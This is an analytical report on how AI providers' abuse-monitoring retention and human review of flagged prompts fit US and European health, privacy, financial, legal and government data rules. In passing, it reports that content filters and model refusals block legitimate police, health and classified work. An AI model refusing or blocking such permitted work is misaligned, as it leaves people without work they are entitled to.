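People often cite HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, as a reason hospitals can't accept retention. HIPAA covers health information that identifies a patient. A hospital may share this information with a company working for it if the company signs a business associate agreement (BAA). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats using a cloud provider for patient data without a BAA as a violation. It reached a settlement with one organisation that had stored the records of more than 3,000 people this way.

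In a business associate agreement (BAA), the vendor agrees to use patient data only as the contract or the law allows, to protect it, and to report any unauthorised use. The vendor must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) contains no maximum storage period, so keeping a prompt for 30 days doesn't in itself break the rules.

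The purpose of the storage is a harder problem. Under HHS guidance from 2003, a hospital may share patient data to get help with its own work, but "not for the business associate's independent use or purposes", except as the vendor needs for its "proper management and administration". A provider could reasonably argue that checking whether a thief has taken over a hospital's account is part of managing its service. The argument is weaker if the provider uses a patient's record to build a better classifier. Permission for management use is optional in the sample agreement, so a hospital has to check whether its own BAA includes it.

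### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements cover

Both companies sign BAAs that cover stored content. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (9 July 2026) requires API customers to have one of four settings: zero data retention (ZDR), Modified Abuse Monitoring, Safety Retention or Private Retention. OpenAI stores flagged text under the last two, and its API documentation allows customers to process patient data under them "even if data is retained". OpenAI chooses the setting unless the hospital has signed separate terms, so a hospital with a BAA may not have ZDR.

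OpenAI's BAA also covers functions that store data by design. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists 23 API endpoints, including those for file uploads, batches and fine-tuning. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI keeps conversations for as long as the contract lasts, unless a user deletes them or the customer chooses a shorter period. OpenAI could therefore keep patient data for years without breaching HIPAA.

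Hospitals should worry more about losing their business associate agreement (BAA). If OpenAI's classifier results indicate "persistent or material violations", OpenAI may withdraw the retention setting and end the BAA after giving notice. The guide sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require a person to check the flags first. Once OpenAI notifies the hospital of the withdrawal, the hospital must stop sending patient data through the API. A poisons unit has more reason to worry than most customers because its routine questions resemble those of someone planning a poisoning.

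At Anthropic, coverage depends on the exact product and setting. The main combinations come from Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, and each assumes that the customer has signed the BAA:

| Product and setting | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it use Covered Models such as Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API, ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
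| Regular API, standard retention | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, standard retention with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, standard retention without the HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

A hospital with the right configuration can therefore send patient data to Fable 5, and let Anthropic keep it for 30 days, without violating HIPAA. But if a hospital uses the regular API with ZDR, an administrator who turns on retention in one workspace to try Fable 5 also takes that workspace outside the BAA. The model will still run normally, but sending it patient data will violate HIPAA.

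Some hospitals couldn't use Fable 5 with patient data when it came out in June 2026. Spencer (2026) reports in *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* that BAAs signed before 2 December 2025 covered Anthropic's API only with ZDR. Coverage for the API without ZDR began with agreements signed from 1 April 2026, so a hospital with an older agreement had to sign a new one first. Spencer works for a company that sells a competing healthcare assistant, so the article's harsher judgements need some caution, but Anthropic gives the same April date for coverage of several API features.

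Anthropic's help pages conflict on whether its business associate agreement (BAA) covers purchases through cloud resellers. One excludes services bought through a third-party cloud provider, while another lists the Claude API in Microsoft Foundry as covered, whether Microsoft or Anthropic supplies the hardware. On Microsoft Q&A (2026), a moderator told a customer that Microsoft's own BAA automatically covered the Anthropic models in Foundry. The moderator's answer is a weak basis for sending patient data, because Anthropic, not Microsoft, is the data processor for Claude there. A hospital would be safer getting written confirmation from Anthropic that names Foundry.

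### A flagged question about a lethal dose

Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes part of a patient's chart into a model and asks how much digoxin, a heart drug, would kill someone with the patient's weight and kidney disease. A classifier wrongly flags the question as a plan to poison someone.

HIPAA wouldn't have applied if the pharmacist had asked the same question without anything that identified the patient. Removing the name and record number may not be enough, since an unusual combination of age, illness and admission date can also identify a person. But many questions about doses need no patient details, and leaving them out is the simplest protection.

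If the prompt does identify the patient, what the hospital needs depends on who employs the reviewer:

| Reviewer's employer | Example | What the hospital must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Claude bought from Anthropic | A BAA with the developer that covers the exact product and setting and permits safety review |
| Reseller | An OpenAI model on Azure, or Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock | A BAA with the reseller that covers the service and permits safety review; if the developer receives content as a subcontractor, a BAA between the two companies |
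| Hospital | Monitoring records held in the hospital's own cloud storage | BAAs with the companies that run the model and store the records; a reviewer with authorised access |

If the hospital buys Claude directly from Anthropic, an Anthropic employee may read the pharmacist's question, and Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. According to Spencer, Anthropic's agreement lets it use limited amounts of patient data for trust and safety work and gives it up to ten business days to report a breach. Anthropic also advises against using the service for diagnosis or treatment in its implementation guide. If the pharmacist uses Claude to decide how to treat an overdose, the hospital would be going against that advice even with a valid BAA. Using Claude to review a medication error afterward would probably be easier to defend.

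If the hospital buys from OpenAI, OpenAI's staff may read the pharmacist's question under Safety Retention but normally not under Private Retention. In either case, OpenAI excludes live web searches from the business associate agreement (BAA), so the pharmacist shouldn't let the model look up the patient's case online.

The reviewer might also think the danger is real and want to call the police. A business associate may disclose patient data only if its business associate agreement (BAA) permits this or the law requires it, and AI providers generally have no legal duty to report threats of violence. The hospital should check whether its BAA permits a voluntary report, and ask the provider to call the hospital before the police.

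If the reviewer works for a reseller, the hospital normally needs a BAA only with the reseller. The regulation, as reproduced by the law firm Bricker Graydon, makes the business associate responsible for getting written assurances from its subcontractors. This rule became important in June 2026, when AWS's terms for Fable 5 on Bedrock required customers to let AWS share their content with Anthropic. InfoQ quoted an anonymous Reddit user with health data who had a BAA with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic for purchases through Bedrock. The user correctly wrote that "we can't legally share" the data without one.

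It was less clear whether AWS or the hospital had to fix the problem. If Anthropic was AWS's subcontractor, AWS needed an agreement with it. But AWS's terms put the data under Anthropic's own data processing addendum, which made Anthropic look more like a separate recipient. In that case, the hospital might have needed its own BAA with Anthropic. The September change largely removed this obstacle by giving the review to AWS's staff. Google Cloud customers who want Fable 5 still need to ask whether Anthropic receives their prompts.

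A reviewer who works for the hospital doesn't need a business associate agreement (BAA), because HHS doesn't count a hospital's own workforce as business associates. The hospital still needs BAAs with the company that runs the model and the one that stores the records. It should also limit access to staff who need it and log each time someone opens a record. An employee can check the chart and clear the flag in minutes, whereas an outsider can't confirm that the patient exists. However, if the patient also works at the hospital, review by a colleague may be more intrusive than review by a stranger.

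### European personal data

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had "been unable to adopt the models" because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The article doesn't identify a rule that the storage would break. The GDPR protects information about people, not company secrets, so it wouldn't stop a bank from sharing a trading program that contained no personal data. It also doesn't set a limit in days, and lets a company keep personal data for as long as it needs the data for a lawful purpose. Willing's claim is much too broad, although the GDPR does impose conditions that some companies may not have met.

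A processor must have the customer's written permission before it brings in another company, called a subprocessor, to handle personal data. Customers often give general permission in advance, in which case the processor must announce each new subprocessor and give the customer a chance to object. The subprocessor must accept the same data-protection duties as the processor.

A customer that is itself a processor has even more paperwork. A payroll company that handles salary records for 400 employers, for example, may have to notify all 400 and amend some of their contracts if it wants to use a model whose developer stores prompts. Anthropic's customers told it that adding another trusted data vendor meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. The law permits the change, but the work can be so expensive that the company gives up.

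A provider's reason for reading the text seems to raise a more serious objection than how long it keeps the text. The GDPR requires a processor to follow the customer's documented instructions. A processor that uses personal data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. For health data, it also needs one of a short list of exceptions. If a provider keeps the insurer's flagged doctor's letter to protect the public from chemical weapons, a European regulator could decide that this is the provider's own purpose. Under Google Cloud's terms, the customer "instructs" it to carry out the review. That wording helps, but a regulator would probably also look at who really made the decision.

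The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, but it doesn't require companies to process everything in Europe. A company may send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, or use safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. In 2023, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

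Many European buyers nevertheless require their data to be processed in the EU. InfoQ quoted Thomas Walawgo, an IT architect in outpatient cancer care, who uses OpenAI's models on Azure because EU-hosted processing is "a key compliance requirement for us". This requirement could come from national health rules, a client or his employer's own policy. If it is a policy, the employer could accept processing in the United States with suitable safeguards, but keeping the data in Europe means it doesn't have to defend that choice to patients and regulators.

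Regional storage also leaves some data out. OpenAI's European option covers customer content but not what it calls system data, such as account information, metadata and usage statistics. If system data identifies an employee, the rules on data transfers still apply to it.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, limits the protection that regional storage offers. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. Investigators still need the legal process that US law requires, which for the content of communications is usually a warrant. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone isn't sufficient grounds for a transfer. A US provider that stores a customer's prompts in Frankfurt could therefore face conflicting legal demands.

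The CLOUD Act alone is a weak reason to reject an American provider if a company already keeps its email and files with another one. But a stored prompt is one more copy that authorities can obtain with a warrant, and it may be held by a company that previously had none of the customer's data. Zero data retention therefore reduces this risk more than a European data centre does, and encryption helps only if the provider can't use the key.

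### Banks and insurers

Financial companies in the EU have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. DORA lets banks and insurers outsource their IT but sets many of the contract terms. The contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the customer and its supervisors must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The customer needs a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business, and it must keep a register of its IT contracts.

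Claims handling is probably an important function for the German insurer in the earlier examples. DORA would allow a provider to store the doctor's letter for 30 days, but the insurer would need to know where it was stored and be able to have someone inspect the arrangements. DORA doesn't require the data to stay in Europe, but a contract that allows processing anywhere in the world is hard to reconcile with the duty to name regions or countries. This could be a legal obstacle to using some "Global" services.

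Audit rights are easier for large customers to get. Spencer notes that Anthropic's standard business associate agreement (BAA), which covers health data, gives customers no right to audit the company. A large bank could negotiate better terms in its own contract, but a small insurer that accepts standard terms online may not be able to. The insurer may be right to say "we cannot use it", but the reason is its weak bargaining position, since the law would accept a better contract.

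A bank can also face these questions even if it doesn't buy an AI model itself. Forrester warned that any supplier could enable a model like Fable 5 overnight, before its customers had assessed the risk. It advised companies to have suppliers disclose which models they use and to tighten the contract terms on logging and retention. Otherwise, a bank could have ZDR on its own account while its document-search vendor sends the same files to a model that stores them.

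Banks also have to control who sees certain information. Suppose an investment banker asks a model to check a memo about an unannounced merger. Insider-trading law doesn't generally forbid sharing the memo with a supplier that legitimately needs it and must keep it confidential. But EU market-abuse rules require companies and their advisers to keep lists of people with access to inside information about a deal. If a reviewer at the AI provider opened the memo, the bank might never learn the reviewer's name.

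The rules on US bank examination reports come closer to a legal ban. The reports belong to the regulator that wrote them, and a bank may show them only to people the regulator's rules allow. A bank can deal with this by keeping the reports away from any model that stores prompts, without banning the model for other work.

Rules like these partly explain why many of Anthropic's customers wanted their own employees to review flags. Anthropic mentioned non-public information, privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic was announcing a product that met this demand, so it had a reason to stress how widespread the demand was. Even so, it wrote only that many customers "found it difficult" to use models with retention, not that the law prevented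 them from doing so.

### Law firms

Lawyers have a broad duty to keep client information confidential. In the United States, state rules generally require them to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access or disclosure. The standard depends on how sensitive the information is and how much the safeguards cost. A lawyer might therefore accept a provider keeping logs for 30 days if the prompts concern a routine lease, but not if they contain a client's confession.

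The Illinois ARDC, the agency that regulates the state's lawyers, warns in its guidance that abuse-monitoring logs may contain client information, that providers often keep them for 30 days, and that human moderators may read them. This can happen even when the model runs with zero data retention (ZDR). The agency considers tools with these logs turned off "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information, but it doesn't forbid the others.

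The same guidance points out that a law firm may not control the retention setting. A firm that buys directly from a model developer can negotiate retention itself, but if it uses a legal research product built on the developer's API, only the product's vendor can do so. The firm should ask the vendor which retention terms apply, since a promise that the product "uses ZDR" may not cover the abuse logs.

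Attorney–client privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality. It lets a client refuse in court to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer, and the client can lose it by voluntarily sharing them with an outsider. Courts generally accept that lawyers need help from translators, document-storage companies and other suppliers who keep the material confidential. Abuse reviewers are a less familiar case because they read the text to enforce the provider's rules, not to help the lawyer. A contract that limits the review and requires confidentiality would strengthen the firm's argument that the privilege still holds, but it would not eliminate the risk of losing it.

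German law adds criminal penalties under section 203 of the criminal code for doctors, lawyers and staff of private health, accident and life insurers who reveal secrets they learned through their work. They may share secrets with an outside supplier as far as the supplier's work requires, but they can be liable if they fail to have the supplier promise secrecy. If the insurer in the example sells any of these types of cover, its staff would have to consider whether a provider's reviewer needs to read the doctor's letter. Because employees could be prosecuted for misjudging that need, they may reasonably treat the condition as a ban.

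A law firm's clients can impose stricter rules than the law does. If a client's contract forbids third parties to keep its documents, even one day of storage would breach it, however secure the storage. Only the client can waive that rule.

### Companies that have refused

Few refusals are well documented, and most of the accounts come from anonymous people:

| Organisation | What it refused or questioned | Origin of the account | Type of obstacle |
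|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Limited employees' use of Fable 5, June 2026 | Unnamed sources in a news report | Internal policy during a legal review |
| Large Dutch bank, unnamed | Claude through Microsoft Foundry | Anonymous Reddit user | Internal policy; any legal reason unclear |
| German company, unnamed | Fable 5 on Bedrock under the June terms | Anonymous Reddit user | Not stated |
| Company with health data, unnamed | Asked how to use Fable 5 on Bedrock lawfully | Anonymous Reddit user | Legal condition: missing BAA |
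| ARC Prize Foundation | Verified tests of Fable 5 | Newsletter that names the organisation | Internal policy |

The best-known case is Microsoft's. In *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*, Babu (2026) reported for Reuters on 10 June that the company had restricted the model while its lawyers studied Anthropic's new requirements. Microsoft was reportedly concerned about customer data and confidential information. Babu relied on a report by The Verge, which cited unnamed sources, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately commented. It wasn't yet clear whether the lawyers would approve the model.

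Nothing in the report suggests that Microsoft found the terms unlawful. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had started offering Fable 5 to customers the day before. Microsoft was apparently willing to let customers accept the terms for their own data before deciding whether to accept them for its own.

The Dutch bank's reasons are unclear. The Reddit user, who works with Dutch financial companies, wrote that the bank didn't allow Claude in Foundry "due to this reason". InfoQ quoted the comment after a passage about the lack of a European processing zone, Anthropic's role as data processor and the possible movement of flagged content outside Azure. Any of these could be the reason. DORA might explain a concern about location, but the bank may have preferred a supplier it already knew.

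*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models and isn't a regulated company, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed secret test questions. The foundation keeps some questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. The article also claims that many businesses declined to use the model, but it gives no number or source.

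### Whether 30 days of storage is ordinary

Supporters of retention can reply that companies already trust cloud services with far more than a month of prompts. Hospitals keep whole patient records in the cloud for years, and banks do the same with account data. Anthropic logs access to the retained data and deletes it after 30 days, which compares well with the safeguards of many suppliers. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic also promised to use the data only for purposes related to safety.

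HIPAA, the GDPR and DORA all allow suppliers to store data under suitable contracts, so storage is not illegal in itself. A company that already lets dozens of software vendors keep its customers' records is being inconsistent if it rejects one more, with stricter access controls than most, and can't explain why.

But abuse logs differ from ordinary cloud storage. A hospital stores patient records for its doctors to use, and it decides who may open them and when to delete them. It normally can't inspect or delete the provider's abuse logs. The article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also contrasts AI providers with large cloud companies, which its author expects not to look at customers' data without a warrant or other legal process. An AI provider may read a prompt because its own classifier made a mistake, and the customer doesn't know what triggers the classifier.

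Anthropic may also keep a flagged prompt for up to two years, even if the flag was a mistake, and a hospital that treats many overdoses may have more prompts flagged by mistake than most customers. A hospital with the right BAA has little legal reason to refuse 30 days of storage, but it has good reason to ask Anthropic how many of the hospital's prompts are kept longer and who has read them.

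## Why government customers often cannot accept the terms

A hospital can usually let an outsider read its data by signing the right contract. Government agencies have less room to negotiate, because public-sector rules often specify which computers may hold the data and who may read it. A provider can break those rules by copying a flagged prompt to an abuse log outside the system the agency approved, or by letting a reviewer who lacks the required clearance, citizenship or background check read the prompt. The agency may then be in breach even if the provider acted within its own terms.

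### Which rule applies to which data

These are the main US rules, in simplified form:

| Type of data | Main rule | Permitted storage | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency data in a commercial cloud | FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services | A service with FedRAMP authorisation at the right level | Staff working under the controls that assessors checked |
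| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 32 CFR Part 2002; for defence contractors, contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | For defence contractors, a cloud service at least equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a marking is stricter |
| Export-controlled technical data | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR); Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Inside the US, unless a licence or exemption allows export | US citizens, permanent residents and some refugees; others may need a licence |
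| Criminal-justice information | The FBI's CJIS Security Policy | Mainly data centres in the US or Canada | People who have passed a fingerprint-based record check |
| Classified information | Executive Order 13526 | Systems approved for its level of secrecy | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know |

A FedRAMP authorisation covers a defined boundary, meaning the machines, software and connections that assessors examined. An abuse log inside the boundary need not cause a problem, but if the log is on a developer's ordinary commercial systems, federal data has left the boundary. AWS's June 2026 terms for Fable 5, which required customers to share content with Anthropic, would have raised this problem. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS advised customers to use Fable 5 in dedicated Bedrock projects and keep their production work under zero retention. This would have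 helped an agency only as long as nobody pasted controlled data into a Fable 5 project.

FedRAMP authorises services rather than the models they offer. Anthropic lists three ways to use Claude at FedRAMP High, the strictest of the programme's main levels: its own Claude for Government, Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, and Google's Vertex AI with Assured Workloads, a Google Cloud setting for customers with strict compliance rules. An official could therefore lawfully send a prompt to Claude through GovCloud but break the rules by sending it to the same model through an ordinary commercial account.

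CUI is information, such as details of a dam's weak points, that isn't secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Reading it doesn't generally require a clearance. But an agency can add a marking such as "NOFORN", which excludes foreign nationals, or "FED ONLY", which limits the document to federal employees. A reviewer who works for AWS or Anthropic isn't allowed to read a "FED ONLY" document, however thoroughly the company screens its staff.

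Under the export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in California. Suppose an engineer at a missile manufacturer asks a model to check a guidance calculation, and a classifier flags the prompt as weapons development. If the reviewer is a French citizen on a work visa, opening the prompt could be an unlicensed export. None of the commercial terms in the earlier sections commits the provider to using reviewers of a particular nationality. The rules exempt some encrypted transfers, but only if nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt the data. An AI provider has to decrypt a prompt to run the model, so the exemption probably doesn't help.

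The FBI's policy on criminal-justice information also applies to contractors who handle the data. A reviewer who has passed an AI company's background check still can't read a suspect's criminal history without passing the type of check the FBI requires. The policy also protects metadata derived from unencrypted criminal-justice data. Anthropic keeps classifier scores on flagged chats for up to seven years. If those scores count as such metadata, keeping them could conflict with the policy even after Anthropic has deleted the text.

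Ordinary abuse monitoring is impossible for classified work. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the internet, so an outside provider can't collect logs from them. If someone copied a classified prompt to an unclassified abuse log, the agency would have to treat it as a "spill", which means isolating the affected machines and removing the data. Any monitoring has to be done inside the network by people with clearances.

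### Why legitimate state work raises flags

Classifiers look for subjects such as weapons, hacking, violence and child abuse, which many public employees deal with in their daily work. A detective summarises a suspect's threats, a cyber-defence analyst asks what a piece of malicious code does, and a public-health laboratory studies how a virus spreads.

AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers, says that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". Its examples are police analysts reviewing threats, healthcare staff processing notes from crisis interventions, and moderators reading user reports. AWS advises agencies to test several models on representative data and measure how often each one refuses.

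A calculation shows how quickly the flags could add up. Suppose a threat-assessment unit sends 100,000 prompts, and one in ten quotes a real threat that someone else wrote. With the error rates in the first invented case in the detection section, the classifier flags 95% of those prompts and 1% of the rest:

flagged share = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.4%

The unit would have 10,400 flagged prompts, none of them abusive, compared with about 1,000 for an office that never handled threats. A scoring system like Microsoft's, which counts the volume and severity of harmful content, could wrongly rank the unit among the worst customers. Suspending the unit would also be more dangerous than suspending most companies, because the unit may need the model during an emergency.

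Some lawful police work is correctly flagged because it breaks the developer's rules. AWS warns that some of these restrictions are absolute, while developers may grant exceptions to others. An agency therefore has to find out whether the developer permits the work before it considers the risk of mistaken flags.

The developers have acknowledged part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, its models for these customers "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic presumably made this change because its ordinary models handled the material poorly. But refusals often come from a model's training, while a separate classifier flags abuse, so prompts to a more willing model could still be flagged just as often.

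AWS's examples are general and don't name an agency. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a provider's employee reading a flagged government prompt without the required clearance or screening. Agencies would have little reason to publicise one, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that the risk is small.

### What happens to abuse monitoring in government products

Microsoft is the only large provider whose published terms clearly reduce abuse monitoring for a government cloud, and those terms are old. Agencies using other large providers have to rely on the commercial terms or ask the provider.

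| Product | Abuse monitoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Azure Government | Partly off; the agency must detect misuse itself | Microsoft documentation from mid-2025 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in AWS GovCloud | Probably storage of all traffic for up to 30 days, with possible review by AWS | General Bedrock terms, autumn 2026; no GovCloud terms found |
| Models in Google Cloud with Assured Workloads | Probably the commercial rules for each model | General terms, November 2026; no specific terms found |
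| Claude for Government and Claude Gov | Unknown | No public terms found |
| ChatGPT Gov | Probably depends on the Azure cloud the agency uses | No public terms found |

Azure Government is a separate version of Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies and their contractors. In mid-2025, Microsoft said that not all abuse monitoring features were enabled there for OpenAI's models. Each agency was responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and stop use that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft left its content filters on by default, so software still checked each prompt and output and could block it. Agencies could apply for different filters, which might help a police unit if the standard ones kept blocking its work.

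Microsoft didn't specify which monitoring features were off, but it said that no Azure OpenAI feature then enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. If that statement covered abuse monitoring, Microsoft's employees would have had no saved prompts to review. The statement most naturally reads that way, but an agency with criminal-justice data should ask Microsoft to confirm it.

The statement on storage may also be out of date. By April 2026, Microsoft was listing the Responses API, which saves message history on commercial Azure, among the functions of GPT-5.1 in Azure Government. The April page didn't mention abuse monitoring. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) reports that three GPT-5.6 models and a service for building AI agents were added on 9 September, but it doesn't mention abuse monitoring either. According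 to Microsoft's commercial documentation, advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off, so the 2025 terms may not cover GPT-5.6.

Azure Government also gets new models late. In April 2026, the newest OpenAI model there was the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1. The April list, which covers only models that Microsoft sells directly, contained no Claude models. The September announcement didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which Microsoft had begun offering to commercial customers six days earlier. The delay helps confidentiality in one way. Microsoft doesn't offer preview models in Azure Government, so agencies there avoid its looser privacy terms for previews.

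Agencies got a new model much sooner at AWS, which released Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government data, on 1 September 2026, the same day as in its commercial regions. AWS's general rules on abuse detection have no exception for GovCloud, so an agency should expect AWS to store its Fable prompts and possibly read the flagged ones.

AWS says that US citizens on US soil operate GovCloud. If the same employees review flagged prompts, they would meet the nationality requirement of the export rules, though not necessarily the FBI's fingerprint requirement. But the abuse-detection rules specify only that AWS performs the review, not which employees do it or where they work. An agency needs those details in writing before it sends controlled data to a Fable model. Alternatively, it can set the retention mode to "none" and use an older Claude model. In at least one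 GovCloud region, it can apply that mode to a single project, which most commercial customers of Fable 5.1 can't do.

Google's case is harder to judge. Its commercial rules provide for logging all Fable traffic and, by default, all GPT Astra traffic. Assured Workloads can restrict where Google stores data and which staff support the customer, but Google doesn't appear to have published whether those restrictions also cover abuse logs and the people who read them. The conflicting statements about whether Anthropic receives Fable 5 prompts are more serious for an agency than for the insurer in the earlier examples, because a transfer could take the data outside the FedRAMP boundary.

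Google also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs Gemini on hardware at the customer's site with no connection to Google or the internet. Google can't collect abuse logs from this system in the ordinary way, so it leaves monitoring to the customer.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies would run in their own commercial or government Azure environment. An agency that chose commercial Azure would therefore need to check Microsoft's ordinary monitoring terms. Anthropic's FedRAMP listing for Claude for Government shows that the service passed a security assessment, but not whether Anthropic keeps flagged prompts for its usual two years or whether the people who review them hold clearances.

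### What US purchasing rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued its main guidance on buying AI, Memo M-25-22, in April 2025. The memo tells agencies to prohibit vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public government prompts and outputs without explicit consent. A provider can obey that prohibition and still store a prompt flagged for abuse or have someone read it.

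The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has since written a standard contract clause on AI, 552.239-7001. It did so under the OMB memo, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026, then adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing rules without formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. It stays in force until GSA either withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, replaces it with a formal regulation. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

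Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This could protect an agency if an engineer accepted Google's Advanced AI addendum or Anthropic's terms for Covered Models without asking a lawyer. But the override helps only if the clause conflicts with the provider's abuse monitoring, which is uncertain.

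The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A provider could argue that looking for stolen API keys is a security service. It would have more trouble arguing that the contract requires an employee to check whether a detective's prompt breaks the developer's policy on surveillance. A provision on abuse monitoring could have removed the doubt, but neither Will nor Wiley reports one.

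It is also unclear whether records about a flag count as government data. The June draft counted metadata as government data, but the final version excludes "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of outputs. A provider might say that a classifier's score falls under this exclusion. However, GSA also added a category called "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A week of biology flags from a public-health laboratory would probably fit this category, even without the text of any prompt, because the flags might reveal an outbreak investigation before it was announced.

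*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists further restrictions in the June draft, including limits on human access to government data, separation from other customers' data and secure deletion at the end of the contract. The draft also prohibited vendors from using government data to train or improve the AI models they supply. An abuse classifier is an AI model, so a vendor that retrained its classifier on an agency's prompts it had wrongly flagged might have broken this rule, even though the agency would have benefited from the correction.

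The June draft also required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve logs for 90 days, though a vendor with zero data retention might have little content to preserve. The final clause requires contractors to report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. If a reseller's contract with an agency forbids human access and a developer's employee opens a flagged prompt, the reseller has to learn of it in time to meet that deadline. The reseller's contract with the developer should therefore require the developer to report such access to the reseller promptly.

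The clause generally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI internally and the government neither receives nor has access to the tool. If a consultant pastes an agency's controlled unclassified information (CUI) into a commercial chatbot to draft a report, the agency may have to rely on the separate CUI rules. State and local police usually buy under their own rules, so the clause won't be in the contracts of many customers with criminal-justice data.

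### Governments outside the United States

The UK government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Staff need only baseline screening for most Official information, but regular access to Secret information normally requires Security Check clearance. Microsoft commits to using reviewers in the European Economic Area only for models deployed there, so a British department on Azure must either accept reviewers in an unspecified place or move its data abroad. In either case, Microsoft does not promise reviewers with British screening. The department could avoid the problem by qualifying for Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring.

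France focuses on who controls the provider. A 2024 law requires central-government bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-European authorities. France's cybersecurity agency certifies suitable services under the SecNumCloud standard, which limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% of the company. A wholly owned subsidiary of an American cloud company can't meet that limit, even if all its reviewers are French citizens with clearances.

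The AWS European Sovereign Cloud comes from such a subsidiary. AWS opened it in Germany in January 2026, keeps it separate from its other regions, and staffs it with EU residents. Many European governments have looser ownership rules than France and may find this sufficient. But its autumn 2026 documentation contains the same abuse-monitoring rules as that of the ordinary AWS cloud. AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", meaning that the people who run the service can't see customers' data, but makes an exception for abuse detection, including the storage of Fable traffic.

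The documentation says that services may differ in the European cloud, so the mention of Fable doesn't prove that the models are available there. The documentation also doesn't say whether the reviewers would be the EU residents who run that cloud. A European police force that uses a model to sort seized images of child abuse would want to know in advance whether AWS might report its evidence to NCMEC, the American child-protection centre.

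According to the same documentation, the temporary exemption for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards ends on 31 December 2026, so if a ministry tests Fable in December, its approval may no longer be valid in January.

### Whether anyone should monitor state users

Anthropic's argument that some misuse shows up only in records kept across sessions and accounts also applies to governments. A spy or criminal who stole an agency's API key would be hard to detect, because the agency's ordinary work already looks suspicious. If neither the provider nor the agency keeps records, the thief might go unnoticed for a long time.

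Public employees also misuse the tools they have. In 2016, the Associated Press reported that American police officers had lost their jobs or faced suspension more than 325 times over three years for misusing confidential databases, in some cases to look up romantic partners, neighbours or journalists. Police forces found many of these cases because the databases recorded who had searched for whom. An AI model that can summarise a person's messages, movements and contacts would be much more useful to such an officer.

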